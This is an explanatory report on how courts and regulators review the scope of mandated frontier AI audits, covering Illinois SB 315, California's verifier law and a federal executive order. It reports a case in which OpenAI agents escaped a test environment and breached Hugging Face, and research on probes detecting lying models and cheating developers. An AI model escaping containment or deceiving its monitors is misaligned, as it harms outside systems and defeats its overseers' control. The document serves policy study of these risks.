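# How courts and regulators review the scope of mandated AI safety audits and evaluations

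## What the scope of an AI audit is and how it comes under review

An AI audit is a structured check, by someone other than the people responsible for the work, of whether a company or an AI system meets a stated standard. An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Auditors often use evaluations as evidence, but they can also compare a company's records with its written safety policy without testing a model. Lawmakers in Illinois, California, New York City and the European Union now require audits or similar assessments from some companies that build or use AI. Someone has to decide the scope of each check: which developers, models, risks and stages of development it covers, what evidence the auditor sees, and which standard applies.

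Scope matters because an auditor can be right about the system examined and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might clear a company's flagship product while nobody examines a research model with broader permissions that the company runs internally. Or the auditor might test one configuration, and a week later the company might switch on a new tool or loosen a filter.

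The vocabulary is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues count any measurement of a model or a company as evaluation, and use "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. So a company cannot tell from the word "audit" alone in a statute whether anyone has to test its models.

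### Where the boundaries run

American state laws on frontier AI cover developers based on computing power, defining a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois, the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would instead use performance, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. A developer that found a way to train with much less computing power could meet their definition but not the Illinois one.

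The choice of risks can narrow an audit's scope as much as the choice of companies. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, schooling or health care to complete yearly impact assessments, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The law addresses discrimination, so an assessor who kept to it would have no reason to ask whether the same system could help somebody plan a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

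A check can also apply before release, after release, or while staff use a model internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that internal use lay largely outside the external checks of the time. Legal definitions can also leave serious events uncovered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because the reportable incidents there concern death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An audit duty worded the same way would not cover such a breach either.

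The outside review of the breach was narrow in a different way, because the reviewers had limited access to evidence. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions set in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

An audit's scope also includes the standard the auditor applies. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer complies with its own frontier AI framework, which sets out the developer's rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks only this could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice.

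### How much assurance an audit gives

The remaining choice is how confident the auditor has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has to the system. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

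| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documentation; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
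| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; records of computing use; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

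An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, all the company's activities are presumed to be in scope, whereas an AAL-1 auditor examines one system and can say little about the rest.

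Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately, and they attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, which is a problem for lawmakers who want to mandate audits. Several of them work at organisations that perform such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in auditors getting deep access.

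They advise letting auditors adjust the scope as the work goes on, because important problems may surface only midway. They argue that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form while critical risks go unexamined. They also want a contract that defines the scope, and they favour writing down the questions and success criteria before the results are in. These aims conflict somewhat, because an auditor who changes the questions after seeing early results loses some protection against bias. As a safeguard, they want the report to list whatever the auditor left out and give the reason, including any refusal of access by the company.

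The contract can settle the scope of a voluntary audit. Scope is harder to settle in a mandatory audit, because a private firm that can widen the scope can also enlarge a legal duty. Lawyers would treat this as a question of delegation, in which a legislature gives rule-making power to an agency or a private body.

### What access, data and computing power buy

Disputes over scope are often about how much of a model the auditor may see. Auditors ask for more access, and companies resist in order to protect trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors and gave them varying amounts of three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the probe).

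In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. Bigger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was fairly large, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

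The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and neither extra queries nor a bigger probe helped. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output then added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

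In the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters). Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored by a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. Even with full access and maximum data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training set but only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra training data often lowered their scores on those other kinds.

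Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the whole bundle of access, data and compute for each audit objective, and that a company unwilling to open its model might offer more queries instead. That exchange looks reasonable for a fairness audit, but it fails in the cheating task, where no number of queries made up for missing access. This matters because a mandated audit has to allow for companies that cheat. The evidence is still early, since the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and the third used a ready-made set of labelled lies. The researchers also had the right answers to train on, which a working auditor would not have.

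### Who draws the boundary

Several kinds of body set the scope of an AI audit. A legislature sets the outer limits when it writes thresholds and risks into a statute. An agency fills in what the statute leaves open and may test models itself, as the European Commission can with general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks). Standards bodies write the technical criteria. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law.

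The audited company helps set the scope of its own audit. It writes the framework it may be audited against. In voluntary assessments it also negotiates the contract, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Gomez and colleagues explain that, inside the company, a chief audit executive proposes an audit plan and the board approves it. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them (access controls, monitoring) or governance, such as who may approve a release. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most direct check on dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases. Governance audits are cheap and not disruptive, which gives a company a reason to prefer them if it can choose.

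The auditor is the fifth influence on scope. Even when the scope is fixed, auditors choose samples, methods and criteria for success, and each choice slightly changes what the audit covers. Stein and colleagues split auditing into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and compared nine industries, mostly through their American regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses only the auditors. The study compared who does each step but did not measure which arrangement works better.

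### How a scope comes under review

A company can sue before a law takes effect. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law on the constitutional grounds of free speech, interference with interstate commerce, unequal treatment, and vagueness, meaning that the law does not tell people what it requires (*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, Baker Botts, 2026). Companies that sue this early usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that pauses enforcement while the case runs. In xAI's case, both sides asked for the order that delayed enforcement, so the court had not ruled on the law itself (*Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, Colorado Politics, 2026).

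A challenger can ask a court to review the agency rule or decision that set an audit's scope. The court considers whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. The rule or decision must be a reviewable act, meaning one with enough legal effect for a court to hear a challenge to it. Informal advice to an auditor may not qualify.

A company can also wait until a regulator seeks a penalty for an inadequate audit, then argue that the law did not cover the model or the risk in question, or that its wording was too vague to follow. Waiting is risky, since the penalty in Colorado could be up to $20,000 per violation.

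Outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups can also request an audit report or test results under a public records law, and go to court if the agency refuses. The judge rules only on whether the records can stay secret, not on the audit's scope, but the documents may show for the first time what the auditor left out. An oversight body can examine the quality of an audit more directly by inspecting the auditor's work. The United States has a board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose quick escalation of disputes during an audit, with independent mediation or arbitration, so that disagreements over access do not stall the work.

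How far a court challenge gets depends on standing, the standard of review and deference. Standing is the right of a particular person or body to bring a particular challenge. A company that must pay for an audit will normally have it, but a member of the public who finds the audit too narrow may struggle to show a personal stake. The standard of review is how closely a court examines someone else's decision, from a fresh look at the whole question to a bare check that the decision was rational. Deference is a court's acceptance of a reasonable decision it might not have made itself, often because the decision-maker knows the subject better. The rules on standing probably favour challenges that seek narrower audits, since those who pay for audits are best placed to sue.

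A short news and web search on 4 December 2026 found no ruling on the scope of a mandated frontier AI safety audit, partly because the Illinois audit duty does not begin until January 2028. The nearest litigation concerns a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to halt that law, though, as Mondaq noted in *When Courts Become The Regulator*, refusing emergency relief does not uphold a law. By July the case was before an appeals court, and legal experts said in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad free-speech ruling there could undermine the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. Until a court takes up an audit case, the closest guidance on how far a mandated check must reach comes from rulings on older kinds of assessment, especially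 environmental reviews. These rulings apply only by analogy, since the judges were not considering AI.

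## Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers and California's approved verifiers

Illinois's audit duty comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a frontier AI framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

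### Which developers need an auditor

The audit duty in section 10(d) applies to "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates. A small lab owned by a big company therefore has to hire an auditor, but a start-up that spent billions on a huge model and sold very little does not. The start-up would still have to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after 2028 has 90 days before the duty begins.

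The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. No state body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice. The Act sets no date for finishing the first report, so the public may not see any findings until 2029.

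### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. For security, the developer may bar auditors from taking notes or making copies, require them to read documents on its premises, and require confidentiality.

The legislature did not mention staff interviews or access to models, and lawyers could argue over whether a model counts as a "material". An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes two proposals that would give more access. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would give auditors timely access to staff as well as records, and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models. This access matters if a developer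 is hiding something. Goyal and colleagues found that a probe shown only a model's final answers could not catch a cheating developer, and an auditor who sees only documents has even less information.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. The report must state who took part in the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, what method they used and what kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. A careful reader could work out the audit's scope from the method and the information reviewed. But the auditor does not have to list what the audit left out, although Brundage and colleagues recommend such a list.

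The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency). Both can ask to see the report itself, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. The Act exempts unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers from public records requests, even when the state holds them.

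Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties over an audit. Depending on severity, these can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it has no audit done, breaks its own framework, publishes a document that does not meet the Act's requirements, makes a misleading statement about risk, or fails to report a serious incident. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. It also does not list withholding a document from the auditor as a violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit done without the document did not satisfy section 10(d).

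### Section 10 or the whole Act?

Some lawyers have described the audit as broader than it is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations. The law firm Cooley gave much the same account in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The enacted text is narrower. Section 10(d) calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and its list of the report's contents uses "this Section" three more times. The same subsection uses "this Act" in the provision giving auditors unredacted copies of published materials, so the drafters evidently distinguished the two. The wording was already in the engrossed bill that the Illinois Senate sent to the House.

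So the audit covers section 10, which includes the framework, the transparency report for each new model, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, the ban on misleading statements, and the rules on redaction. It does not cover incident reporting (section 15), registration and fees (section 18), or whistleblower protection (section 20). A developer could fail to report a serious incident and still get a clean audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report such incidents.

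Section 17 gives the law firms one argument that the audit covers incident reporting. It lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the Illinois Act once the Agency has designated that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting that are at least as strict as "those required by this Act", which suggests that legislators believed their own audit covered incident reporting. An Illinois court would probably still follow the plain words of section 10(d), because a rule about recognising federal laws would be an odd place to expand the audit duty. A cautious developer might have its auditor check the incident reports anyway.

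### Auditing a developer against its own rules

Under section 10, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows the framework it wrote. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks from its staff's use of its models. The last topic extends the audit to internal use, which outside checks have mostly missed.

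The Act sets no minimum for any of the ten topics, so an auditor who thought a developer's danger threshold was recklessly high could not report it as a breach of section 10. The developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Supporters of the law accept that this limits the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls it "relatively modest" because the auditor does not judge what a model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. The Center also warns that several labs have published frameworks too vague to audit, with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can never find that a company broke such a promise. The penalties make the problem worse, since a developer risks a fine only for breaking a precise commitment.

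Section 10(f), which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, might let an auditor look beyond the framework. The ban is part of section 10, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer's public claims are accurate, which seems hard to do without examining the test results behind them. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The required assessment of internal controls could also widen the audit. Levi and colleagues read it as covering controls for complying with the Act, but the Act does not state that limit. An auditor could read it more broadly to include, for example, the controls that keep a model inside its test environment.

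Lawmakers could instead have required auditors to judge the quality of the framework. The draft Great American AI Act would have federally licensed auditors assess the adequacy of a developer's framework twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic's proposal would have evaluators publish any disagreement with the developer's own estimate of risk. Both approaches would make audits more informative, but they would require auditors who can defend a view on how dangerous a model is.

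### Who can say what the auditing standards are

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Accountants also have rules for checking whether a client has complied with stated requirements, which an AI auditor could borrow. Those rules would help the auditor gather evidence and stay independent, but would not help decide whether a developer's tests for bioweapons knowledge were adequate.

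Opponents of the bill objected mainly to this gap. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told an Illinois House committee on 26 May 2026 that no auditing standards for frontier model safety existed and that nobody certified or licensed the auditors. Its testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, asked for a veto. Its request (CCIA, 2026) cited Virginia legislation that ordered a study of the field and urged Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors existed and which standards they would apply.

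In its testimony, NetChoice criticized a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but neither was still in the version of the bill the Senate had passed five days earlier. Its complaint about auditing standards did apply to the text that became law.

The NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create the demand that leads auditors to develop methods. It also argued that checking a company against its own rules does not require agreement on how to measure safety. This argument is the most persuasive, because an auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing which tests are best. It is weaker for the ban on misleading statements, where the auditor has to know something about the actual risk. The forecast that auditors will be ready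 in time is open to doubt, given how little assurance Brundage and colleagues thought achievable at the start of 2026.

An agency could settle the matter by writing rules for audits, but the Act does not give that power to any agency or to the Attorney General. The Act requires the Agency to set up a channel for incident reports, design the registration form, collect fees, designate equivalent federal laws and, from 2029, send the legislature and the Governor a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act. The Agency might look for a general rule-making power elsewhere in Illinois law, but if it relied on one, developers could object that the legislature listed the Agency's tasks in detail and left this one out.

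The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Developers could ignore the guidance, and a court might refuse to review it because it has no legal effect. Without binding rules, auditors and professional bodies will work out the standards themselves, much as auditors of online platforms in the EU have had to cope with undefined terms. A judge would rule on those standards only if the Attorney General sued.

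### Vagueness

A developer could argue that the audit duty is too vague to be constitutional. The leading US Supreme Court case on vague business regulation, *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), came from Illinois. A shop there challenged a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that judges should tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in limits on speech, and more where the penalties are civil than where they are criminal. It also held that a business challenging a law before it is enforced must show that the law is vague in all its applications.

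Under that test, an early challenge to the whole audit duty would probably fail. SB 315 regulates companies and carries only civil penalties, and some violations would be obvious, such as hiring no auditor. The Court loosened the "all applications" requirement in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), but that case concerned a criminal sentencing law. A court might look more closely if a developer persuaded it that the audit burdens free speech.

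An older case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), is more useful to developers. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality, because a locality could have several rates. It contrasted this with laws that use technical terms whose meaning is well known to the people who must obey them. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is such a term in accounting, but NetChoice in effect complains that it has no such meaning in frontier AI. The *Flipside* Court also relied partly on businesses often being able to ask officials what a rule means. A developer in Illinois can ask, but the Act gives no official the power to give a binding answer about audits. *Connally* is a weaker precedent against a civil statute, however, because the Oklahoma law carried criminal penalties.

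### Delegation to private bodies

A developer could also argue that the legislature has handed public power to private auditors and to whoever writes their standards. The classic precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors if enough miners agreed.

The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service with mandatory contributions from telecoms companies. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the challengers argued that this company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the final decision and the company only advised it.

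An Illinois auditor has even less power than that company, because it cannot set a charge and its report binds nobody. The Attorney General and then a judge decide whether a developer broke the law. The auditing standards are more open to challenge, since no Illinois official approves them as the FCC approves the fund's figures. If a professional body tightened its standards, developers might have to pay for a wider audit that no public official had agreed to.

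Both cases concern federal laws, but a challenge to a state law would depend mainly on the state's own constitution. The Illinois Supreme Court set out its approach in *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), a dispute over an insurance regulator's power to write a standard fire policy. The court asked whether the legislature had identified the people and activities the law covers, the harm it should prevent, and the general means the regulator may use. SB 315 is clear on the people and the harm. The question about means fits poorly, because the legislature gave no regulator power over the content of audits.

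The delegation argument also conflicts with the vagueness argument, so although a developer can plead both, evidence for one will tend to weaken the other. If professional bodies supply accepted standards, the phrase is not very vague, and if nobody supplies them, no private body has received any power.

### A defence to a penalty

A developer's best opportunity may come later, if the Attorney General sues over a particular audit. Suppose a developer hires a competent firm that reviews documents but tests no models, and the Attorney General claims the audit was too thin to meet generally accepted standards. The developer could answer that nobody had told it testing was necessary. It could cite *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not warned them beforehand that brief swearing or nudity could count as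 indecent.

The judge would have no agency rule on audits to defer to when deciding what section 10(d) requires. That helps the developer in the early years. Once several rounds of audits are public, a developer whose auditor did far less than other developers' auditors could hardly claim it didn't know more was expected.

Lack of notice is a poor defence for a developer that broke its own framework, since the developer chose the wording. The Attorney General may find evidence of the breach in the audit report, which must describe material deviations, and Cooley warns that such reports can become "roadmaps for regulators". The developer would have to argue that its framework meant something else, or that the breach was minor and deserves a small penalty.

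### Who cannot sue

Developers can sue, often before enforcement if they face a credible threat of a penalty, as the Supreme Court held in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). Trade associations can sometimes sue for their members. The state might object that a suit filed well before 2028 comes too early. OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to sue, since both endorsed the bill.

The Act creates no private right of action, so people who think an audit is too narrow cannot sue a developer for breaking the Act. This applies to customers, campaign groups, rival companies and victims of an incident, and to auditors who do not get the documents they need. Cities cannot impose stricter rules, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

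Other laws still apply, so someone harmed by a model could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use a published audit as evidence. The state's Whistleblower Act protects employees from retaliation after a report about a violation, but that case would be about the retaliation. A dispute over section 10(d) therefore reaches a judge only when a developer wants less auditing or the Attorney General wants more. If the Attorney General is satisfied with weak audits, nobody else can use the Act to object.

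### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the Act takes effect, but the break-in shows how the Act's definitions work. This example assumes that the agents ran on a frontier model and that nobody was injured. Section 15 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", of which the Act defines four kinds, to the Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

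| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury | No, because nobody suffered injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Almost certainly not. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the Act's list of dangerous conduct, and so is a model evading its developer's control, but the scale was too small: the definition requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
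| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury | No, for the same reason as the first |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Possibly |

Only the fourth kind is arguable. Being under test would not by itself excuse OpenAI from reporting what the agents did, since a test of hacking skill, for example, is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. But escaping from a test environment does not meet the definition if the agents simply found a hole and went through it, though it might if they disguised their activity to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

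OpenAI would make that decision first, and the state might never learn if it decided wrongly. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, as any member of the public may, but the Agency can choose whether to review such reports. OpenAI would also have to send the Agency, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state would learn of the break-in this way only if OpenAI had assessed that kind of risk and mentioned the episode in the summary.

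An audit would have had to cover the break-in only if OpenAI's framework covered it. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If OpenAI had promised in the framework to run hacking tests only on isolated machines, the escape would suggest a breach, and the auditor would have to describe any material breach. If the framework contained only a general commitment to manage such risks, the auditor could mention the break-in under internal controls but could also reasonably leave it out.

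### Why California and New York have no audit duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley, though legislators in both states considered one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to assess compliance with their own safety protocols, and to send the results to the Attorney General. Illinois later enacted a similar requirement.

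The California Assembly's privacy committee found that legislators had also removed audit duties from SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on bias in health care AI. In July 2026 the committee reported that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI. It drew a possible explanation from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified professionals who answer for their mistakes. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That may be right, but the committee inferred it from a letter by opponents, who had other reasons to dislike audits.

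According to the NYU Stern Center, New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement similar to the Illinois one, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". The Center favours audits, so this is one side's account.

### California's designated verifiers

California has instead decided to build a supply of auditors before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). CIO Dive describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2025 version would have applied only to audits required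 by state statute. California had almost no such requirements.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep client records. A month later it had become a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models as safe. A developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used the certificate as a complete defence. The next version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

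By June 2026 the bill had shifted to public standards. A seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have written two sets of them, a "minimum compliance standard" for testing whether an AI system met the safety requirements in state law and an "advanced safety standard" for testing whether it went substantially further.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also feared that the commission's standards would work like regulations without the safeguards of the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which gives the public notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment, and gives the courts a basis for reviewing the result. The bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow that Act, and the committee's staff suggested tying the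 standards to it.

Legislators instead deleted the commission and the two sets of standards in amendments of 24 August, according to a letter the next day from the Business Software Alliance (BSA 2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The group welcomed the change but still opposed the bill.

Under the enacted law, California's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028, the date Illinois's audit duty begins. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate them. The agency must also have procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading audit reports. An earlier text defined an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum safety requirements. The final text narrowed this to an assessment of a company's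 internal controls for complying with state law, which is closer to the Illinois model.

California's law is much weaker than Illinois's for now because it does not require companies to hire a verifier, although California, unlike Illinois, has a public body that vets auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated verifier to show that its Illinois auditor is competent, and an Illinois court might treat California's criteria as evidence of best practice.

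Since the audits are voluntary, developers have little reason to sue over their scope. A firm that fails to win designation, or loses it, has the most obvious grounds for a challenge, and the Chamber's question about procedure could matter again in such a case. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that a state labour agency's written enforcement policy was void because the agency had applied it generally without public rule-making. A rejected verifier could make the same argument if the Government Operations Agency adopted its criteria after consulting only the working groups that SB 813 requires.

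A judge could also examine an audit's scope in an ordinary lawsuit over harm from an AI system. SB 813 makes an audit done under an "identified" standard relevant to such a case but not conclusive, which is far less protection than the bill's 2025 versions offered. The BSA complained that the bill did not explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it fits the system and the harm in question. It also asked for a clause barring claimants from using the lack of an audit as evidence of negligence. The enacted law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. A claimant can still argue that the company chose not to hire a state-designated verifier, and companies may start buying audits to avoid that argument.

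## The US government's unpublished pre-release review of frontier models

Illinois and California set the scope of their audits in public statutes. The federal government also checks frontier models, but it has refused to publish the seven-page document that contains its rules. Public information about the review comes from an executive order, news reports and a lawsuit over records.

### What Executive Order 14409 created

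President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, sixty days to build a set of secret tests and a voluntary scheme for developers.

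The tests, which the order calls a "classified benchmarking process", measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the NSA designates models after consulting other officials. The state laws use thresholds based on computing operations, so a developer can work out for itself whether they apply. Under the federal order, a developer has to ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". As worded, the order covers only cyber risk, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

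Under the voluntary scheme, which the order calls a framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days;
- help the government choose "trusted partners", which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's thirty-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though people often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than thirty days.

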